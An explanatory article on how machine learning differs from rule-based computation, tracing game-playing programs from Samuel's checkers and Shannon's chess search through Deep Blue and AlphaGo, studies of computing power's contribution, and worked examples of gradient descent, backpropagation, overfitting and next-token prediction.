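# Raw computing power and machine learning: how they differ, and why machine learning is said to be advancing fast

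## What is the difference between calculating and learning?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples or rewards. Most other software, from the pocket calculator to the payroll system, follows rules that programmers wrote in full beforehand. The source of a program's rules is what sets machine learning apart. Computers have become vastly faster since the 1950s, and speed matters to machine learning, but other software runs on the same kinds of computer. Even a task small enough to do on paper can show the difference.

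### Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, twice

A *program* is a list of instructions for a computer. An *algorithm* is the method those instructions express, a procedure definite enough to follow step by step without guessing. The algorithm for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit fits on one line, F = 1.8C + 32. Given 22, the program multiplies by 1.8, adds 32 and returns 71.6. It is correct the first time it runs, and running it again doesn't improve it.

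In Jovian's *The Basics*, a programming exercise for beginners, the program receives sample temperatures (0, 8, 15, 22 and 38 degrees Celsius) and their Fahrenheit equivalents instead of that formula. It starts with F = wC + b and arbitrary values for w and b. If w = 1 and b = 0, for example, it converts 22 degrees Celsius to 22 degrees Fahrenheit, which is almost 50 degrees too low. The program calculates its errors on the samples, adjusts w and b slightly to reduce them, and repeats. After many rounds, w is close to 1.8 and b is close to 32, and the program can convert temperatures that were not among the samples. An ordinary function would do the job just as well, but it would not be machine learning.

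The adjustable numbers w and b are the program's *parameters*, and the process that adjusts them is *training*. Finding the slope and offset of a line is the most basic machine learning problem, according to *Basic training loops*, part of the documentation for Google's TensorFlow software library. Its example is a little more realistic, with 1,000 points scattered at random around a line with slope 3 and offset 2. Hardly any point lies exactly on the line, so the program has to find the line that fits them best overall.

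Machine learning is useful when people cannot write down the rule a program should follow, but unnecessary for a formula that schoolchildren know. Google's *Say hello to the "Hello, World" of machine learning*, another tutorial, starts with software that must tell what a person is doing from how fast the person moves. The software can classify movement below one speed as walking, above it as running, and above a higher speed as cycling. This scheme fails for golf, because a golfer walks, stops, swings and walks on. A programmer could keep adding exceptions, or could instead collect recordings of people walking, cycling and playing golf and use training to find the pattern.

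A *calculating program* follows rules that were all written by people and do not change with experience. A *learned system* is one whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. People still write much of any learned system. In the Celsius exercise, they chose the samples, the straight-line form of the answer and the procedure for reducing the errors, and only the numbers 1.8 and 32 came from the data.

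Once trained, the learned converter performs the same operations as the other program, one multiplication and one addition, so you can't tell from the operations alone which one was learned. Training is also arithmetic, but much more of it. *Computing power*, or compute, is the number of elementary arithmetic operations that a machine performs, in total or per second, and both kinds of program use it. They therefore differ in where their rules come from, not in the kind of hardware they run on.

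Most of today's learned systems are *neural networks*. A neural network is a much more flexible formula than a straight line, which has only two parameters. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own weights, which are the network's parameters, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple bend, such as turning every negative total into zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Without the bends, all the layers together would amount to one linear formula. Tom Mitchell's slides for his textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) show a small network called ALVINN that steered a vehicle at 70 miles per hour on highways. It took in a picture of 30 by 32 points, passed it through four units in the middle and ended in 30 outputs, ranging from sharp left to sharp right. With every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, that makes 3,960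 weights. Mitchell lists the system among problems too difficult to program by hand. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, have many billions of parameters.

### What counts as learning

Mitchell also gave the field its standard definition, which Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces for students. A program learns if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with experience E. In the second Celsius program, T is converting temperatures, P is the average error and E is the set of sample pairs. The first program does not meet the definition because its results were perfect from the start and could not improve.

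The definition doesn't specify how a program must improve, so it is very broad. Riddle (1999) pointed out in lecture notes that it covers programs that only store earlier answers and look them up again. It even covers a database whose users keep adding entries, since the database then answers more queries correctly. Most people would hesitate to call that learning because it lacks generalisation, the ability to handle cases that were not in the experience. The Celsius learner does generalise, since it converts 30 degrees, which was not in its experience.

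### Samuel's checkers program

One of the earliest learning programs used both sorts of learning, storing and generalising. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel (1959) described how an IBM 704 computer learned, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play the game better than he did.

Playing by calculation alone was impossible in practice. Samuel estimated that a program exploring every path through a game would have to consider about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each position it reached. It then picked the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine, a method known as minimax. How well it played depended on the score, which was a weighted sum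 of features of the board, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel did not know the right weights.

One version of the program learned by rote. It eventually saved about 53,000 positions from its games, along with their scores. When a saved position came up in the look-ahead, using its stored score in effect let the program search several moves further. It learned to play good openings, but its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

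The other version generalised. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, all with equal weights at first. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play. After each move, it compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had raised the position's earlier score, and if it was lower, it gave them less. The program moved any feature that repeatedly proved uninformative to the back of a reserve list and replaced it with another. Alpha's opponent, Beta, was a copy that kept its weights fixed during a game and adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha won.

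Alpha played extremely poorly in the first seven games, then won six of the next seven. Good amateurs who tried the program after that found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of 28 games it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Alpha lost five of the last seven games, but this did not mean it was getting worse, because Beta had been inheriting its improvements. The learning was still erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that what had counted in favour of a position now counted against it. After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

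Samuel's results supported his claim that a program can learn to outplay its author, but they did not show mastery of checkers. In his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that the improved program still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the impression that checkers was a solved game had spread after the program's much-publicised win over a player named Robert Nealey, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

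Much of the 1959 program was Samuel's own work. He wrote the rules of the game, the look-ahead, the list of features and the procedure for changing the weights. He would have liked the program to invent its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also mentioned what he called the neural-net approach, which starts with a randomly connected network and trains it by reward and punishment. He thought this might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that anyone could then build were far too small. His own method worked straight away, but it required new programming for every new application.

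### Why speed is not ability

Samuel believed that the computers of 1959 were already fast enough for machine learning of his kind, and that what people lacked was an understanding of its principles. The pocket calculator makes the same point from the other side. It beats every human being at arithmetic and can do nothing else. A faster chip would give the same answers sooner, and the list of things it can answer would not grow by one item. Even a smart watch does sums billions of times faster than a person can, according to Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, an opinion piece from the magazine's former blog network. Yet NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it had human "computers" in the 1960s, because arithmetic is only one kind of mathematics and someone had to work out how to turn the other kinds into sums. (The article's view of what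 AI cannot do has aged badly, but this argument does not depend on it.)

The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that speed alone will not produce AI, and that a flawed algorithm on a faster machine just gives the wrong answer faster. As a boy, he wanted to make a programmable calculator that held 36 keystrokes intelligent. He then got access to a supercomputer at Imperial College London and wrote a chess program for it, on a stack of punched cards two feet high, which he says "wasn't very good".

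Learning does not require speed if the task is small enough. In 1961 Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a machine for noughts and crosses out of 304 matchboxes, one for each board layout it might face. After every game, they made the moves that had led to a win more likely and those that had led to a loss less likely. The machine improved with play, even though it had no processor.

Computing power still matters. Samuel's program had about 30 seconds per move, and on a faster machine it could have looked further ahead and played better checkers without any learning. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used the same approach on a much larger scale. Extra speed improves such a program only at the task it already has.

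### Narrow and general

A system is *narrow* if it can do one kind of task, and *general* if it can do many kinds, including some that nobody built it for. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a classification from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate breadth and performance separately, so a system can be excellent but narrow. They put calculator software at the bottom, as narrow and not AI. They also class Deep Blue as narrow, but rank it with the top one per cent of skilled people at chess. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give two examples of narrowness: a self-driving car cannot make a legal move on a chessboard held up to its camera, and the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall. They add that generality is a matter of degree, and that there is no single correct way to weigh one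 ability against another. A system that learns can still be narrow, as Samuel's program was.

People also disagree about what counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the term for the purposes of the European Union's AI Act. According to *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the definition excludes systems that run only on rules defined by people. The National Law Review gives spreadsheets and chess programs that rely solely on minimax as examples. This exclusion matches the distinction between calculating and learning. But the Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule could achieve, even if they technically use machine learning. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*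 criticises this second exclusion as badly reasoned. The Celsius learner is a learned system by any technical standard, but it probably does not count as AI under European law.

### What each kind gains, and how it fails

| | Calculating program | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | People write all of them | People write the training procedure and the general form; training supplies the numbers |
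| What more computing buys | The same answers sooner or, in a game program, a longer look ahead | Longer training and more parameters, and often better performance |
| What more data buys | More cases to process, with the same rules | Usually better rules, if the data are sound and resemble the cases to come |
| How it fails | A wrong or missing rule causes the same error until someone rewrites it | Faults in the data or the goal become part of its behaviour, and the cause can be hard to find |

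If a programmer types 23 instead of 32, every conversion comes out nine degrees too low, and anyone who reads that line of code can see why. If the Fahrenheit thermometer used for the training samples reads two degrees too high, the learner settles on 34 instead of 32 and still fits the samples perfectly. A person can still spot that mistake when there are only two parameters, but would learn very little from reading through ALVINN's nearly 4,000.

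Samuel ran into this problem early, when bad play by opponents often misled his checkers program. If a position turned out well only because the other side blundered, the program rated it as a good one, so he had to make it respond more cautiously to results that were better than expected. The choice of goal mattered even more. He fixed one feature by hand, the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at that.

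Much larger systems also fail in ways people would not expect. The International AI Safety Report found in early 2026 that general-purpose models can excel in complex settings and still make mistakes when counting the objects in front of them, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. People can work out a calculator's limits from its rules, but they usually discover a learned system's limits only by testing it.

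## How far can a machine get by calculation alone?

In a few games, calculation alone is enough for perfect play. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from any one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives the rule for telling who is winning. If the pile sizes are written as binary numbers, one under the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move is losing. A machine that followed this rule existed by 1950. It never made a mistake, so a faster version could not have played better.

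Nobody has found such a rule for chess. Following every line of play to the end of the game, which Samuel ruled out for checkers, is even less practical in chess. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. This growth, in which each move multiplies the possibilities, is called the combinatorial explosion. A machine that checked a million games per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position would not work either, because there are about 10^43 positions.

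### Looking a few moves ahead

Shannon proposed that the program stop calculating after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. His formula starts with the piece values that beginners learn: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, so nothing can make up for losing it. The program adds up White's pieces and subtracts Black's. It then takes off half a point for each weak pawn White has beyond Black's number, and adds a tenth of a point for each extra legal move. If White is a knight ahead but has two more weak pawns and ten fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. Shannon called the half point and the tenth rough estimates.

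The program combines these scores by minimax, the method that Samuel later used for checkers. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program scores nine final positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, which is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White should play the first. One of the nine positions may have a higher score, but White can't count on reaching it because Black would choose a different reply. A deeper search works the same way, carrying the scores back towards the present position by taking the highest on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

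Stopping the search in the middle of an exchange can produce a misleading score. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula briefly puts White nine points ahead. Programs therefore follow captures until the position is quiet before they score it. Even so, *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes a fault that all chess programs of the time shared, called the horizon effect. In one position, Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns. A search of eight half-moves (single moves by either player) ends before the queen is captured, so the program gives away four pawns and scores the queen as saved.

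Searching deeper helps, but the number of positions to score rises quickly. Marsland puts the average number of moves available in a chess position at about 35, so looking six half-moves ahead means scoring 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions per second, would have needed 9 seconds for that. Looking eight half-moves ahead means scoring about 2.3 trillion positions, which would have taken it 3 hours.

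### Skipping branches that cannot matter

A program can leave out most of this work without risk of changing its choice. In Shannon's example, suppose the program has scored all three replies to White's first move and found that the move guarantees +1. It then turns to the second move, and the first reply it tries scores −7. It can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 or less, which is worse for White than +1. If the program tries the −6 reply to the third move first, it can skip the other two replies there too. It has then scored five positions instead of nine.

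This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program drops any line of play that falls outside these limits.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it starts with the −7 move, then takes the −6 move and leaves the best one until last, each move looks better than the one before, and it has to score all nine positions. In the ideal case, where it always tries the best move first, the number of final positions for W moves per position and a depth of D half-moves is

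W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. Three moves and two half-moves give 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example. For eight half-moves in chess, the formula gives 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million positions instead of 2.3 trillion.

The table applies the formula at Deep Blue's speed to chess and to Go, a board game with an average of about 250 moves per position.

| Search | Every branch | Ideal pruning |
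|---|---|---|
| Chess, 8 half-moves | 2.3 trillion positions, 3 hours | 3 million positions, 0.015 seconds |
| Chess, 12 half-moves | 3.4 × 10^18 positions, 535 years | 3.7 billion positions, 18 seconds |
| Go, 6 half-moves | 244 trillion positions, 2 weeks | 31 million positions, 0.16 seconds |
| Go, 12 half-moves | 6 × 10^28 positions, 9 trillion years | 490 trillion positions, 4 weeks |

No program can always try the best move first, since finding that move is the purpose of the search, but it can guess well. Programs try captures early, along with moves that have just refuted a similar line. They also search to a shallow depth first and begin each deeper search with the best move from the last one. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well this worked in tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In the parts of the tree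 searched deeply, the first move tried was good enough to end the search of that branch at least 90 per cent of the time, wherever such a move existed. In earlier reports they collected, four chess programs examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum number of positions.

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so programs also keep a table of positions they have already searched. Plaat and colleagues found that this cut the minimum amount of searching needed to look nine half-moves ahead in chess to about a quarter of what it had been. They also showed that the usual minimum was not the true minimum, because a different good move sometimes gives the same result with less searching.

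With ideal pruning, each further half-move in chess multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35, instead of by 35. This lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation, though the work still grows exponentially with depth.

### Deep Blue

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) writes that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a master-strength chess computer from Bell Labs, ran a thousand times faster. His project began with an earlier machine, Deep Thought, and led to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. The processors searched the first part of the tree of possible moves and passed the resulting positions to the chips. Each chip could generate moves, search a few half-moves further and score the results in hardware.

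In their paper *Deep Blue*, the machine's designers, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit its success to speed and also to search extensions, which followed forcing lines further than others, a database of grandmasters' games and a complex scoring formula. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, compared with the ten terms in Shannon's formula. Deep Blue was almost entirely a calculating program, since the team set the great majority of the weights by hand and used automated analysis in only a couple of places.

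Deep Blue got better with experience, but people did the learning. Kasparov won the first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. The team then redesigned the chip and added well over a thousand features, some to correct weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. People still dispute whether that made it intelligent, but it had beaten the strongest player in the world with rules that people wrote.

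### What ten times the computing power buys

One match can't show how much of a program's strength comes from the computer. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied this question using decades of records from five fields. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the average gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

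| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation that computing accounts for | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero appear in the source list |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | None named |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | AlphaFold 1 and 2 |
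| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | None named |

An *Elo rating* measures playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player who is 242 points ahead should score about 80 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. According to the fitted line, a chess program should score this much against a version of itself with a tenth of the computing power.

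The relationship is often summed up as exponential input, linear output. In chess the fitted line is

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second).

Each tenfold increase in speed adds 242 points, so a thousandfold increase adds 726. Weather forecasts follow the same pattern. The average error of the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. On the fitted line, cutting the error by one more degree would take a thousand times the computing power.

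The shape of the tree largely explains this for chess. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a program needs six times the speed to search one half-move deeper, which agrees with the square root of 35. It also reports experiments from the 1970s in which versions of Belle played each other at different depths, and each extra half-move added about 200 Elo points. Ten times the speed allows a program to search about 1.3 half-moves deeper, which adds about 260 points. IBM's engineers used a similar rule, 200 points for ten times the speed, when they planned the hardware for Deep Blue. By that rule, Hsu's thousandfold speed-up added 600 points, roughly the difference between a master and Kasparov.

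Traditional weather forecasting programs solve equations from physics for blocks of air. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far small measurement errors spread, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. Learned weather models came later and work differently.

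Some of these figures reflect learning as well as calculation. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, the strongest programs in the Go series, were learned systems, so the 246-point figure combines two kinds of program. The protein figure is even weaker evidence about calculation alone, because two of its five data points are AlphaFold 1 and 2, which used trained neural networks. Thompson and colleagues also report a more direct test from Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers to predict protein shapes. The project computed more candidate shapes for each protein and changed nothing else. According to the paper's regression table, ten times the computing added less than one point out of 100, although the text describes the gains as 3 to 8 per cent. By either account, the gain was far smaller than the jump to AlphaFold.

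The oil figure comes from a single company. The researchers had meant to study four, but two had too few data points and they did not trust the data for the third. That leaves chess and weather as the best evidence. (The paper dates Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to 1996, a year early.)

Even there, a straight line through several decades can overstate the effect of computing, because programs and measuring instruments improved over the same period. As a check, Thompson and colleagues compared the changes from one data point to the next. The gain in chess fell to 93 Elo points, worth an expected score of about 63 per cent, and computing accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation. The gain in three-day forecasts fell from 0.33 to 0.21 degrees, and for forecasts of four to seven days the effect was too small to tell from chance. This is a harsh test, since programmers need time to make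 use of a new machine. To show cause and effect, the researchers rely mainly on engineers' own experiments, such as running the same forecast with twice the computing time to see whether it improves. Those experiments show that computing helps, but not that it is responsible for 88 per cent of the improvement in chess.

### Better programs on the same computer

A cleaner way to separate the two is to run a new program on old hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment that did this with a modern chess engine. Slowed to the speed of a 1994 personal computer with a 100-megahertz 486 processor, the engine still played at Kasparov's level. With better software, a home computer could have done in 1994 what took a supercomputer in 1997. The 1994 date is approximate, because the experimenter simulated the old machine by limiting how many positions the engine could examine, and left it more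 memory than a 486 would have had.

The engine was Stockfish 8, whose scoring formula people still wrote by hand. Its advantage over Deep Blue came from many small improvements in how it chose which branches to search and how it scored them. Modern hand-written engines also became much stronger than human players. In 2021 the best version of Stockfish had a rating of about 3,550, compared with the human record of 2,882, although by then its scoring included a small neural network.

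Grace collected similar evidence from six fields and found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of that, though the estimates were very noisy. Hardware also accounted for about half of the progress in physics simulations. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when certain quantities have to be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same computer. Competition programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions, improved more slowly, by 5 to 15 per cent a year. The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power grew ten-thousandfold in that time, and Grace could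 not tell how much of the gain came from the extra computing power.

She warns that some of these examples make progress look faster than is typical. The physics and integer programming results became well known because progress had been fast, whereas the satisfiability competitions set their tests in advance. Her estimate for chess is still more believable than the 88 per cent from the fitted line, because it draws on programs that ran on the same hardware. Faster computers and better hand-written methods probably mattered about equally.

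Extra speed also seems to help less as a program gets stronger. In the Belle experiments, the rating gain from each extra half-move of search shrank once the program passed 2,000 Elo points and a depth of seven half-moves. The straight line is an average over programs of very different strength, so a program near the top should gain less than that average.

### Why Go held out

After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. One reason was the size of the tree of possible moves. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. In *AI and Play, Part 2*, the historian Hansen Hsu (2020) puts the number of possible Go boards at 10^170.

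With ideal pruning, Deep Blue's speed would have covered six half-moves of Go in a fraction of a second, as the table of search times shows, so size was only part of the problem. Pruning also needs reliable scores, and Go players had no counterpart to chess's nine points for a queen. All stones are alike, and whether a group of them is strong or doomed can depend on stones on the other side of the board. Between the late 1980s and 2000, the best programs played young trainee professionals for prize money in the Ing Challenge. The programs needed a head start of many stones, and during part of that period their best result improved from winning with 17 extra stones to winning with 13.

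The next advance was again a method that people wrote. In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no scoring formula. The program plays out many partly random games from a position, counts how often each side wins, and spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. Programs soon reached the level of a strong amateur on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. More computing power still helped. Grace found that a typical program won about 65 per cent of its games against a copy with half the power, but that each further doubling added less.

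Programs of this kind never beat the best professionals on the full board without a head start. AlphaGo did in 2016, when it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the time. It still used tree search, but one neural network suggested which moves to examine and another predicted the winner. Hsu explains that both networks learned from records of human games and from thousands of games AlphaGo played against itself.

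## How does a machine improve from data?

The Celsius learner reduced its errors by repeatedly making small adjustments to its two parameters. The usual method for calculating each adjustment is *gradient descent*, which, with refinements, is also used to train language models with billions of parameters.

### Gradient descent on paper

Take three temperatures: 0, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius, or 32, 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. To keep the numbers small, let x be the Celsius temperature divided by 10, so x is 0, 1 and 2. The model predicts the Fahrenheit temperature as wx + b. Because x is in tens of degrees, the right values are w = 18 and b = 32, but the program starts with both at zero.

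Every prediction is then 0, and the errors are −32, −50 and −68. The *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. Here it is the mean squared error, (1,024 + 2,500 + 4,624) / 3 = 2,716. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out and makes large errors count more.

The program next needs the gradient, which is the slope of the loss for each parameter, or how fast the loss changes as that parameter rises. Calculus gives

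slope for w = 2 × the average of (error × x)

slope for b = 2 × the average error.

For w, the three products are 0, −50 and −136. Their average is −62, so the slope is −124. For b, the average error is −50, so the slope is −100. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. The program multiplies each slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the parameter. That gives w = 12.4 and b = 10. The predictions are now 10, 22.4 and 34.8, still too low but much closer, and the loss is about 783. The program then repeats the calculation with the new errors.

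| Steps taken | w | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,716 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 10 | 783 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 250 |
| 6 | 23.8 | 22.7 | 34 |
| 100 | 18.03 | 31.96 | 0.0007 |

By the second step, w overshoots its correct value, and it climbs to nearly 24 before coming back down, because a steeper line partly makes up for b still being too low. After 100 steps, the converter turns 30 degrees Celsius, which was not in its data, into 86.05 degrees Fahrenheit, when the correct answer is 86.

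People choose the step size, and one that is too large ruins the training. With a step size of 0.5, the first step would take w to 62 and b to 50, and the loss would nearly double to 5,135. Later steps would overshoot by more and more. A very small step size avoids this but makes training slow.

### Billions of parameters

For the converter, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss for a large neural network has many valleys, and gradient descent is used to find a good one but isn't guaranteed to find the best. Training also starts differently, from random weights, because if every weight began at zero, all the units in a layer would receive the same corrections and remain copies of each other. There is too much data to go through before each step, so the program estimates the slopes from a small random batch and uses a new batch for the next step.

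Finding the slopes is the harder problem. *Backpropagation* finds them all in one pass backwards through the network, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running it forwards. The program could instead raise each parameter slightly in turn and run the network again to see how the loss changed, but a network with a billion parameters would need a billion runs for a single step.

A network of two units in a row is enough to show the method. The first unit multiplies its input by u, and the second multiplies the result by v. If u = 2, v = 3 and the input is 1, the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16.

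The backward pass starts at the output, where the slope of the squared error is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. The parameter v multiplied a 2, so its slope is −8 × 2 = −16. To reach the first unit, the program multiplies −8 by v, which gives −24. The parameter u multiplied an input of 1, so its slope is also −24. This is steeper than the slope for v because the second unit triples any change in the first. With a step size of 0.01, v rises to 3.16 and u to 2.24. The output is then 7.08, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to about 8.5.

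In a larger network, a unit usually feeds many others. The program adds up the slopes that come back from all of them and uses the sum to work out the slopes one layer further back. A unit passes nothing back for an example if its bend turned a negative total into zero. Each parameter's share of the error is an estimate of how the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. The estimate becomes less accurate as the steps get bigger, which is another reason to keep them small.

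### Generalising and memorising

A program that only stored the three temperature pairs would have zero loss on them but no answer for 30 degrees. Low loss on the training data is therefore weak evidence of learning, so developers set aside some data that the program never trains on. The program's loss on this *held-out data* shows whether it generalises. If developers repeatedly use the same held-out data to choose between versions, they end up with one that suits those particular examples, so careful developers keep another set for the final test.

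Models often memorise in a less obvious way than storing pairs. Suppose the thermometer is slightly off and the three readings are 32, 52 and 67. The best-fitting straight line, 17.5x + 32.8, misses every reading by a degree or two. A curve with one more parameter, 32 + 22.5x − 2.5x², passes through all three exactly. At 40 degrees Celsius, the right answer is 104. The line predicts 102.8, but the curve predicts 82 because its extra parameter was used to fit the thermometer's errors. When a larger network does this, its loss on the training data keeps falling while its loss on held-out data stops falling or rises, a fault called overfitting.

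Testing a system on held-out data that resemble its training data does not show how it will handle something different. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training pictures included leopards but no such sofas. It also reports that early versions of ChatGPT said ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The usual trick question, which is common on the internet, compares one kilo of each, and the model repeated the answer to that version. Chollet concludes that language models are helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data. Reasoning models have since made that conclusion outdated, but the two examples still illustrate memorisation.

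Finding test text that is new to a language model is difficult because these models train on so much of the internet that published test questions, or close variants, are often already in the training data. Earlier studies cited in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models tend to score better on test questions whose words are common in that data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI evaluated GPT-4.5 by relying less on public tests and more on its own program code, which it had deliberately kept out of training.

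As a neural network grows, its loss on held-out data often falls, then rises, then falls again, an effect known as double descent. The loss first falls as the network gains enough parameters to capture the pattern, then rises as it starts to fit the noise. Older theory suggested that the best size was therefore somewhere in between, and that large networks should overfit badly. But the loss often falls again once the network is larger than the size at which it can just fit every training example. This happens even though large networks can memorise their training data. An image network can learn completely random labels for its training pictures, where there is no pattern to find.

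Part of the explanation is that the training method favours some solutions over others. Suppose the converter has just one reading, 50 degrees Fahrenheit at x = 1. Any w and b that add up to 50 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent from zero always ends at w = 25 and b = 25, because both parameters receive equal corrections. Of all the perfect fits, this pair has the smallest sum of squares. Large networks have countless ways to fit their data, and gradient descent seems to favour relatively smooth and simple ones. More parameters also make more smooth solutions available. This tendency helps only when it suits the problem (for the converter, 25 and 25 are wrong), and no complete theory yet explains why it suits images and language so well.

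### Predicting the next token

Language models learn mostly by guessing how text continues, in a stage called *pretraining*. They handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes a training loop in which the network starts with random parameters and predicts each token from the ones before it. The program then calculates the loss, and backpropagation adjusts the parameters to make the actual text more likely.

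The loss is *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gave them these probabilities:

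| Correct token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average of the last column, 2.48, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^2.48, or about 12, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely words. If training raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.08, the log-perplexity would fall to 2.13. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero, but no model can do that with real text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.

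Prediction is also a form of compression. With base-2 logarithms, the same calculation gives the number of bits two computers need to exchange the sentence exactly if both have the model. The sentence needs about 14 bits, compared with 184 at the usual eight bits per character. Greene notes that on long texts, practical coding methods get very close to the calculated limit.

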